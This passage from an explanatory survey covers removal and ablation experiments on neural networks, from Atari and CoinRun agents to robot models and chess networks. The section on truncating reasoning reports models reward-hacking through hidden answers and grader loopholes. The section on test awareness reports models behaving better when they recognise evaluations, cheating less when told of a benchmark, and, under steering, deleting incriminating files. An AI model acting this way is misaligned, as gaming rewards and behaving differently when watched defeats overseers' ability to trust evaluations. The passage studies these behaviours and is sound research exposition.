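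However, the agents had never met an invisible opponent in training, and an unfamiliar picture might confuse a network whatever it relies on. A second version of the game, LazyEnemy, partly addresses this objection by keeping every object visible. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the game holds the opponent's paddle still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). The paddle therefore gives no clue to where the ball is going. Performance dropped in this version too.

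The same group built more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. Difficulty cannot explain a lower score on an easier game. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary networks, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of them. SCoBots lost less than 30 percent in nine games.

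The results of Blüml and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that agents consistently learn shortcuts. They chose the 15 variations partly because most agents had done badly on them, so the results don't show how common such failures are. An agent can also fail on an easier game without having relied on a cue like the opponent's paddle in Pong. For example, an agent that has learned to let each car pass before stepping forward might wait forever beside a parked car, even though waiting was sensible in the original game. In Pong, the decision tree had identified a specific cue before anyone removed it. When no cue has been identified beforehand, a lower score shows that the agent relied on something in the original game, but not what it was.

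### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of an agent that succeeded in training without using information it should have needed. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places instead, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still avoid obstacles, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

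Moving the coin was more useful than deleting it would have been, because an agent that had learned to look for coins could still score well. Without a coin, no agent could have earned any reward, whatever it had learned.

An agent that just runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment. Its trained agent reached the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, this result would look like partial success, but the trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

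These tests show that the agent was not following the coin, but they do not show what it was following instead. It could have learned to run to the right or to go to the wall at the end, since both lead to the same place in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two rules by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which fits the rule "run to the right".

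The training method also used a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An agent acting on these estimates would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The two components had therefore learned to respond to different features of the same levels, and neither responded mainly to the coin.

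Putting the coin at a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents could find a coin anywhere if the training levels had spread it over the rightmost 20 percent. Other tasks may need more variation. In a maze with cheese as the target, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese's positions in training covered quite a large area.

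### Robots that can do without instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for tiny shifts in where the objects start. A model could therefore score well by memorising what to do in each scene.

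Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, replaced the instruction given to a model called OpenVLA-OFT with empty text. The model did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out one object among several. The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. Blacking out all the cameras also reduced success to nearly zero, which shows that the model relied on camera input. Zhou and colleagues report similar behaviour when they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd". When they removed the target object, the gripper closed on the empty spot where the object usually stood.

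Fei and colleagues concluded that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. Later measurements show that this depends on the model and the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three models on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, with these success rates in percent before and after they removed the instruction:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
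|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |

Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT lost almost none of its performance on the Object tasks and nearly all of it on the Goal tasks. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) attribute the difference to how much the instruction adds to the image. Each Object task has its own arrangement of items, so the layout identifies the task. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. When Xie and Alanwar swapped in the instruction for another task, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out 97 percent of the time in the Goal scene but at most 1 percent of the time in the Object scenes. A single model trained on all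 the task groups showed the same pattern. The model can follow instructions, but it doesn't use them where the layout was enough to identify the task in training.

A cue can predict the task perfectly without the model learning to use it. Xie and Alanwar trained a model on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image, a different colour for each task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the model followed the instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a model trained without squares. They suggest that the model could already turn instructions into actions, so it gained nothing from learning the colours. Finding a possible shortcut in the training data is therefore a reason to run a removal experiment to check whether the model uses it.

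The replacement value matters here as well. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 with an added steering method then succeeded on 96.2 percent of the Object tasks, while ordinary π0 with no instruction succeeded on 26.8 percent. The steering method may explain the difference, or empty text may disrupt the model in a way that a meaningless command does not. The comparison can't separate these explanations because both the model and the replacement changed.

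Changing the scene and the instruction separately shows more clearly what a model relies on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, did this with six models, recording where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of the models still reached almost exclusively for the requested object's old position. Either the scene as a whole or the name in the instruction could have triggered a memorised movement. To find out which, the researchers left the scene as it was in training and asked for a different object that was already there. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the scene's usual target. But π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. These three responded to the instruction, but they used it to recall a location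 instead of finding the object in the image.

The sixth model, π0.5, reached a moved object in 42 of 200 trials, or 29 by a stricter count that excluded possible lucky hits. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from the instruction to the arm's movements inside the network, this number rose to 64. In the original scenes, the same block made almost no difference, and the model reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. The object's remembered and visible locations match in those scenes and conflict only when it has moved.

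Fang and colleagues found another way to weaken such habits. They gave three models unfamiliar instructions in familiar scenes, and the average success rate was 20 percent. When they removed the object that the models had learned to pick up, the rate rose to 40 percent.

### Delete, move or retrain

These robot models learn mainly by imitation. Training adjusts them to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified a basic problem with this. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on through most of every braking manoeuvre, so an imitator can predict braking very well by watching the light and never looking for pedestrians. On the road it won't start to brake, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The imitator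 has mistaken an effect of the driver's action for its cause, which is called causal confusion. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes the typical symptom as low error on the recordings and poor performance in use.

An experimenter who suspects the light can test it in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Experiment | Result if the agent brakes because of the light | What it shows |
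|---|---|---|
| **Delete:** cover the light and test the same agent | It no longer brakes | The agent relies on the light, unless the altered dashboard itself confused it |
| **Move:** switch the light on when the road is clear | It brakes | The light can trigger braking without any danger on the road |
| **Retrain:** cover the light and train a new agent | The new agent may learn to watch for pedestrians | An agent can learn the task without the light |

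As with engineers' ablation studies, retraining doesn't test the existing agent, and its result can even seem to contradict what happens when information is removed from that agent. Delfosse and colleagues found that their Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle, then deleted it from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. The new agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, and they learned to return steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. Someone who had run only this experiment might have concluded that the paddle was unimportant, although the original agents could not play without seeing it.

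Removing a feature from training can also be misleading, because it may stop a new agent from learning the task even if the finished agent no longer uses the feature. The agent may need it only early in training. Similarly, Lenski and colleagues' programs never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions.

De Haan and colleagues made deletion part of the training method. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes their method as separating the observations into distinct factors, training a policy that can act on any subset of them, and then trying different subsets in the environment to find out which factors should influence the action. The last step is essential because judging by the recordings alone would favour the dashboard light. But the number of subsets doubles with each factor, and de Haan and colleagues had tested their solution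 only in simplified settings, where they had added the misleading cue themselves.

The copycat problem is a common natural case. Demonstrators usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so an imitator that can see the recent past may learn to repeat its own previous action. Similarly, a driving agent that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each case has so far needed either its own fix or a resource-intensive general remedy in which the demonstrator keeps supplying the right action while the agent practises. None of the individual fixes has been shown to work on another case.

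### Cutting a language model's reasoning short

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A hard problem should require that reasoning, so if a model can answer without most of it, the model may be getting the answer some other way. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Their method, TRACE, works best for exploits that the written reasoning does not mention.

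In one experiment, researchers trained models on maths problems with the correct answer hidden in the prompt as the problem's ID number. One model's reasoning arrived at a wrong result, then switched to the hidden answer at the end. Although the switch looked like an ordinary correction, the model already gave the hidden answer when the researchers cut its reasoning off early and forced it to respond.

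TRACE cuts each piece of reasoning at several points and has the model answer immediately. For maths problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and calculated the fraction that earned the reward. If *r*(*p*) is the expected reward after a fraction *p* of the reasoning, the score is the area under its curve:

*TRACE score* = ∫₀¹ *r*(*p*) d*p*

If the forced answers always earn the reward once the model has 10 percent of its reasoning, and never before, the score is 0.9. If they earn it only after 90 percent, the score is 0.1. Wang and colleagues classified scores above the model's average before training as hacking.

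They also needed an independent way to identify the real hacks. When the prompt contained a hidden answer, they replaced it with a wrong number and checked whether the model then failed. Other loopholes were in the grading program. One version, for example, accepted any negative number as correct, so they fixed the fault and regraded those responses.

The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When a small model had learned to use hidden answers, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 on maths, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 on maths when only part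 of the training data contained a loophole. The researchers planted all these loopholes themselves and expect real ones to be subtler.

A high score can have causes other than cheating. A model may be able to answer an easy problem from the start and write a long explanation anyway, and if training encourages this habit, scores will rise. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the rise on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they had not tested this. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses earns the reward a quarter of the time wherever its reasoning is cut off, giving a score of 0.25. Training might also raise scores by teaching a model to solve problems in fewer steps, although the scores of models trained without loopholes stayed flat in these experiments.

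TRACE can also miss hacks. If the model was already using a loophole before training, the threshold will be too high. An exploit that takes as much work as the task itself would not produce early success. TRACE also needs some reasoning to cut short, and one small model learned to skip the reasoning and go straight to an exploit. Using the score as a penalty in training could make hacks harder to detect. Wang and colleagues expect that models would then learn to exploit the loophole only after writing out all of their reasoning.

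To find out where the early answers came from, Wang and colleagues sorted the responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the problems in the two groups differed. The model correctly identified the ID numbers. An investigator can then change the ID number in the prompt and see whether the answer changes too.

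## What can switching off parts of a trained network establish?

Besides blanking out an instruction or cutting off a model's reasoning, researchers can switch off part of the network itself while it runs, to find out which internal signals its behaviour depends on. The results can be hard to interpret because the value that replaces a missing signal can do damage of its own, and later parts of the network often make up for the loss.

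### Units, layers and directions

Each unit in a network produces a number, called its activation, and a layer produces a list of them. To ablate a unit or a layer, an experimenter overwrites its activations partway through the computation and lets the rest of the network continue.

A network can also represent something as a pattern across many units, which researchers call a direction. Let *h* be the list of activations and *d* the pattern, scaled to length 1. The product *h* · *d* measures how strongly the pattern is present, and the experimenter ablates the direction by subtracting exactly that much of it:

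*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

A related method, steering, subtracts a fixed amount *s* of the pattern, however much was there:

*h*′ = *h* − *s* *d*

If the pattern's strength is 2, ablation brings it to 0, while steering that subtracts *s* = 5 brings it to −3. Steering against a direction can therefore reverse a signal as well as remove it.

### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write *M*(*x*) for the network's output on an input *x*, and *M*ₐ(*x*, *v*) for its output when the experimenter holds part *A* at the value *v*. If *A*(*x*) is the value that the part normally takes on input *x*, the three most common ablations are:

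| Replacement | Output of the ablated network |
|---|---|
| **Zero** | *M*ₐ(*x*, 0) |
| **Mean** | *M*ₐ(*x*, average of *A*(*x*′) over a reference set of inputs) |
| **Resampled** | *M*ₐ(*x*, *A*(*x*′)), where *x*′ is another input drawn at random from the reference set |

The choice can reverse a verdict about which part matters more. Suppose a network's answer is a number and two units contribute to it. Unit 1 outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, and a later layer subtracts 10 from this before adding it to the answer. Unit 2 outputs −3 or +3, equally often, and the later layer adds it directly. Each ablation changes the answer by this much, as an average of the squared change:

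| Replacement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | 101 | 9 |
| **Mean** | 1 | 9 |
| **Resampled** | 2 | 18 |

Zero ablation makes unit 1 look about 11 times as important as unit 2, while the other two methods make unit 2 look nine times as important as unit 1. Unit 1 normally raises or lowers the answer by only 1, but setting it to 0 shifts every answer by 9 or 11 because the later layer still subtracts 10.

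The parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, all read from and add to a shared running total. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant part can shift this total enough to disturb later parts that do matter. In the paper's experiments, preserving performance required keeping more parts with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

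The mean can also be an unusual value. A unit that outputs either 0 or 20 has a mean of 10, which later layers may never have received. Resampling avoids this, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, calls it probably the most principled choice because every replacement value occurs naturally on some input. But the value may not fit the rest of the network's activity. If one part's replacement value comes from a question about France while the other parts process a question about Japan, the network is in a state that no single question would produce.

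Ablating with mean or resampled values also leaves some information in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete what varies across the reference set and keep what is constant. If every reference input is an English sentence with two names in it, the ablation can remove the identity of the names but not the fact that the text is English. This helps researchers who want to study one narrow task, but what they remove depends partly on the reference set.

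Ablation results also depend on the test inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored more than 79,000 connections in a small language model by the average change in performance after ablating each one. The scoring was repeated for 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. The rankings of the connections fell into roughly five groups. Problems with the longer number first gave different rankings from problems with the longer number second, and in some cases the model's accuracy differed by more than 20 percent between the two orders. Some connections mattered for addition in general, but an experimenter who tested only one kind of problem could easily have dismissed a connection that mattered for another.

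### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can harm performance. Deletion removes information that the rest of the network would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion is of interest when measuring how much a part contributes.

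Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's output with the constant that does the least damage:

*v*\* = the value of *v* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*ₐ(*x*, *v*), *M*(*x*))

Here *L* measures the difference between the ablated network's prediction and the original one. No formula gives this constant for a real network, so a program starts from the mean and improves the value step by step. A constant carries no information about the current input, so the deletion is as complete as with zero. If zero does more damage than the best constant, spoofing must account for all the excess. In the two-unit example, the best constants are 10 and 0, which are also the means.

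Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. By their reasoning, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing the median part came from inserting the zero rather than from losing what the part contributes.

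A fourth method, used for comparison, takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names. This keeps the rest of the network's activity consistent, but it works only for tasks where someone can construct such sentence pairs. Its ranking of the parts had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, but only 0.590 with the one from zero ablation. The agreement with optimal ablation is encouraging, although it doesn't test either method against a known answer.

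In another experiment, Li and Janson looked for the parts of a larger model that supply a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They removed the subject's name from the input, then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability came back. When they removed the name by adding random noise, restoring one block of five layers recovered 20.2 percent of that probability. Replacing the name with an optimal constant separated the useful layers from the others more sharply. The best block then recovered 42.6 percent, while recovery from a group of apparently unimportant middle layers fell from 7.0 to 1.7 percent.

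The method is impractical for a search that removes thousands of connections one after another, because the best constant for one part depends on which other parts are missing, and refitting the constants each time would take too much computation. The definition also allows constants that the part never produces. A fitted value might reduce the error by shifting every answer towards the most common one, which would make the part look less important than it is.

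Optimal ablation has not become the standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists it among the available methods but uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. Repeating the experiments this way takes much less compute than fitting constants for optimal ablation. If two methods with different faults give the same ranking, that ranking is less likely to be due to the replacement value.

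### Self-repair

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, removing a useful part may do little damage because the rest of the network can compensate. In a transformer, the final running total determines a score for every possible next word, so researchers can calculate a part's direct effect, the amount it adds to the correct word's score, without removing the part. If a part has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect and studied it by ablating whole layers.

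In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether models compensate for the loss of single attention heads, parts that carry information from one position in a text to another. In one experiment, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the effect over a million word fragments. They found that several models compensated for the loss of many heads in their later layers. This self-repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still did some damage. But it varied greatly from fragment to fragment, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

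Some of this repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer calculates its scores, it divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is amplified. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the removal, then:

*change in score* = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × *original score* + (*S*/*S*′) × *change in direct effect*

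Suppose the correct word's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which the amplification raises to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because individual measurements vary so much. They also examined a head with no attention heads or other processing layers after it. Zeroing it sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word, and only the division could have caused the increase.

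Another kind of repair comes from units that partly cancel the output of earlier parts. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A third possibility is that some heads can do the same job but normally don't, because an earlier head has already done it. Researchers had found such backup heads in GPT-2 small when studying how it completes sentences about Mary and John.

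Backup heads resemble the two detectors in the smoke alarm, except that the second may be idle until the first is gone. To measure what the first head normally does, an experimenter can record the outputs of the later parts in the intact network and hold them at those values during the ablation. The change in score then measures the head's ordinary contribution rather than how well the network performs without it.

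Single ablations remain useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the others, so they still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair is more likely to cause errors in judging borderline parts.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Removing a part is more informative when other evidence already suggests what it represents. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. This network proposes a move from the current position without a separate search through possible continuations. It might have learned only rules of thumb, or it might work out later moves internally.

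The network processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes words, so the researchers could examine its activity square by square. They chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead. They then trained a probe on the network's activations to predict the best move two turns ahead. The probe was right 92 percent of the time in positions where the network found a single best line.

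The probe showed that information about a future move was present, but the network might never have used it. Jenner and colleagues therefore replaced the activity on one square at a time with activity from an altered position. Replacing it on the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. They also ablated attention heads and found some that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

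Together, the probe, replacements and ablations are good evidence that the network uses look-ahead in these positions. Without the probe, the replacements would have shown only that certain squares mattered, perhaps because a piece there was under attack. The probe alone might have detected a by-product of choosing the first move.

The puzzles were specially selected, and later work shows how much the mechanism varies. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the replacements and ablations on puzzles where the network finds the right move at an intermediate stage and then discards it. A lesion cannot lower the success rate on puzzles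 the network already gets wrong, so the experiments measured the odds it still gave the right move. The paper concludes that learned preferences for other moves override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a real look-ahead mechanism and still play a move that goes against its result.

### Plans in Sokoban and hazards in CoinRun

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the network activity of an agent that plays this game. The probes could predict the directions in which the agent would later cross squares and push boxes. The researchers could also steer the agent onto a different route by adding the pattern for that route to the network's activity.

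Adding patterns showed that the signal can control the agent's route, but not whether the agent would fail without it, which removing the signal would test. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, got closer to the mechanism by reading the network's weights. They found groups of units that mark, for each square, which way a box there will move. Connections between these units extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values spread back from obstacles to erase paths that don't work.

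Switching off part of a network can test an existing explanation of how it works. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identified patterns of activity that responded to particular objects in the game CoinRun, then edited the network's weights to blind the agent to a chosen hazard and recorded how it failed. An agent blinded to buzzsaws failed much more often because of buzzsaws, while its failures from other hazards changed little. This is much better evidence for their explanation than a lower total score would be, because general damage to the network would probably have made the agent worse at avoiding every hazard.

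### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers have used steering to test whether a language model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If so, the good behaviour could disappear in ordinary use. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic's report on the new model, describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. More than 80 percent of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test, and the model never took the harmful action.

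The researchers selected 14 directions that seemed to represent recognizing a test or something close to it, such as fiction or suspicious content. Four were differences between the model's activity on two sentences, such as one describing a test and one describing a real conversation. The other ten were features, which are directions that an automated method had found in the model's activity. The researchers steered against each direction at every position in the text.

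All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to at most 8 or 9 percent, but most of the 14 produced rates between 0 and 5 percent. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a rate of about 11 percent without any steering.

Strong steering in any direction can disrupt a network, and a disrupted model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. The researchers therefore steered against ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no harmful actions. The control requires directions of equal size, because weaker steering would do less damage whatever the direction represented. But the researchers had standardized the size of only the features. The four directions made from pairs of sentences varied in size, so the random features were not a matched control for them.

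The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model from the same training run was more sensitive to steering, and its rate of harmful actions sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that the final model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that training had also improved its behaviour in other ways.

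Later experiments used a different set of scenarios and scored misbehaviour on a scale. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that steering an early version of the model against three directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Control directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving and one about it leaving, had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

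Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports a steering experiment on 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model tended to mention tests. Steering against one of three directions clearly increased misbehaviour and reduced mentions of tests. The increase in misbehaviour alone is weak evidence, because the five control directions had effects on misbehaviour "of comparable or smaller magnitude". The drop in mentions of tests is stronger evidence, because the controls did not produce it consistently.

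Steering along a direction can also change more than the direction's label suggests. The June card cites a finding that the direction from testing to conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. The same direction produced the most striking example in the 2025 card, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggested at the time that the steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. Random directions cannot rule out such explanations, because a random direction is unlikely to make a model friendlier. A better control would steer against friendliness and other suspected side effects separately, at the same strength.

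Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same kind of dependence. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering a model's awareness of tests can change how far it complies with harmful requests. In 43 percent of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs of test recognition connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

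An experimenter can also change the input. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and the sentence may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Adding a sentence of similar length about something else, such as the task's file format, would show how much of the drop came from the original sentence's content.

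## How well do removal methods work on systems already understood?

Nobody knows exactly how Claude recognises a test, so researchers can't check the results of the steering experiments against the right answer. They can find out how far to trust a removal method by trying it on a system they already understand. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did this with the ten-neuron network they had built to mislead an analyst. Others have used a microprocessor, simulated strokes, and neural networks trained to work in a particular way.

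### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate the voltage on every wire. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and activates the parts that carry it out, such as the circuits that add two numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to a similar description.

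The researchers simulated the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games. Each lesion clamped one transistor in its "on" state, and a game counted as failed if the system never drew the first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

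Clamping some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong. The game relies on those transistors, but their job is not specific to it. The chip went on sale in 1975, before any of the three games existed. Its transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two digits, and a game fails if its opening instructions happen to need a job that the clamped transistor can no longer do. Other programs may need the same job. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" for this reason.

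The 1,565 lesions with no effect are also hard to interpret. A transistor may matter only later in the game, or another transistor may perform the same function. Clamping a transistor on also changes nothing if it would have been on anyway.

Jonas and Kording thought lesions would be more informative if the processor did only one thing, such as the same arithmetic operation at every step, but they did not try this on the chip. An experimenter could, for example, run one program that only adds numbers and another that only copies them. Both would need the clock and the instruction decoder, but only the first should need the adder. The experimenter could also see which digits of a sum came out wrong, which is more informative than seeing whether a game starts. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues took a similar approach when they disrupted their agent's connections only while it stood on food. Jonas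 and Kording also suggested that theory would help, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

Fakhar and Hilgetag replied that the experiment had failed because it removed only one part at a time. Their Space Invaders network partly supports this, because multi-lesion analysis found an interaction there that single lesions had missed. But nobody knew beforehand how that network worked, so they could not check the method against a known answer. Multi-lesion analysis would also still single out the Donkey Kong transistor, because a transistor that only Donkey Kong uses would have a positive Shapley value for that game and zero for the others.

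The all-or-nothing score would cause another problem. At least 1,560 transistors are individually essential to Donkey Kong. If an experimenter adds all 3,510 transistors in random order, on average only one or two are still missing when the last essential one goes in. The game cannot start before then unless some of the missing parts happen to cancel each other's effects, so nearly every combination would score zero. If either of two transistors could do some necessary job, the pair would receive credit in fewer than one order in a million. The analysis would divide almost all the credit equally among the essential transistors, which single lesions had already identified.

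A narrower behaviour with a more detailed score would help with both problems. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest splitting a behaviour into components and calculating the contributions to each. Kording later worked with them on the moment-by-moment values described by Fakhar and colleagues.

### Simulated strokes

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, including Hilgetag (2024), compared four methods on problems with known answers. They used real brain damage from 581 stroke patients, mapped onto 41 brain areas, but simulated the patients' symptoms. In the simplest simulations, a patient lost an ability if damage to one chosen area exceeded a threshold.

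In other simulations, the ability depended on two areas. It needed both (synergy), needed either one (redundancy), or failed when exactly one was damaged (mutual inhibition, which imitates the paradoxical lesion effect). The researchers also ran graded versions, in which performance depended on how much of each area was intact.

Two of the methods judge each area separately, and the other two consider all areas together:

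- **Lesion Symptom Correlation (LSC)** correlates the amount of damage to an area with the patients' scores.
- **Lesion Symptom Mapping (LSM)** compares the scores of patients with and without damage to an area.
- **Multi-Area Pattern Prediction (MAPP)** trains a program to predict scores from the damage to all areas, then measures how much worse its predictions become without the data on one area.
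- **Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA)** predicts the scores for missing combinations of damage and calculates Shapley values from them.

The table shows the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as responsible or not.

| Simulated deficit | LSC | LSM | MAPP | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, threshold | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, graded | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
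| Synergy, threshold | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Synergy, graded | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Redundancy, threshold | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Redundancy, graded | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |
| Mutual inhibition, threshold | 41 | 47 | 95 | 95 |
| Mutual inhibition, graded | 23 | 45 | 79 | 94 |

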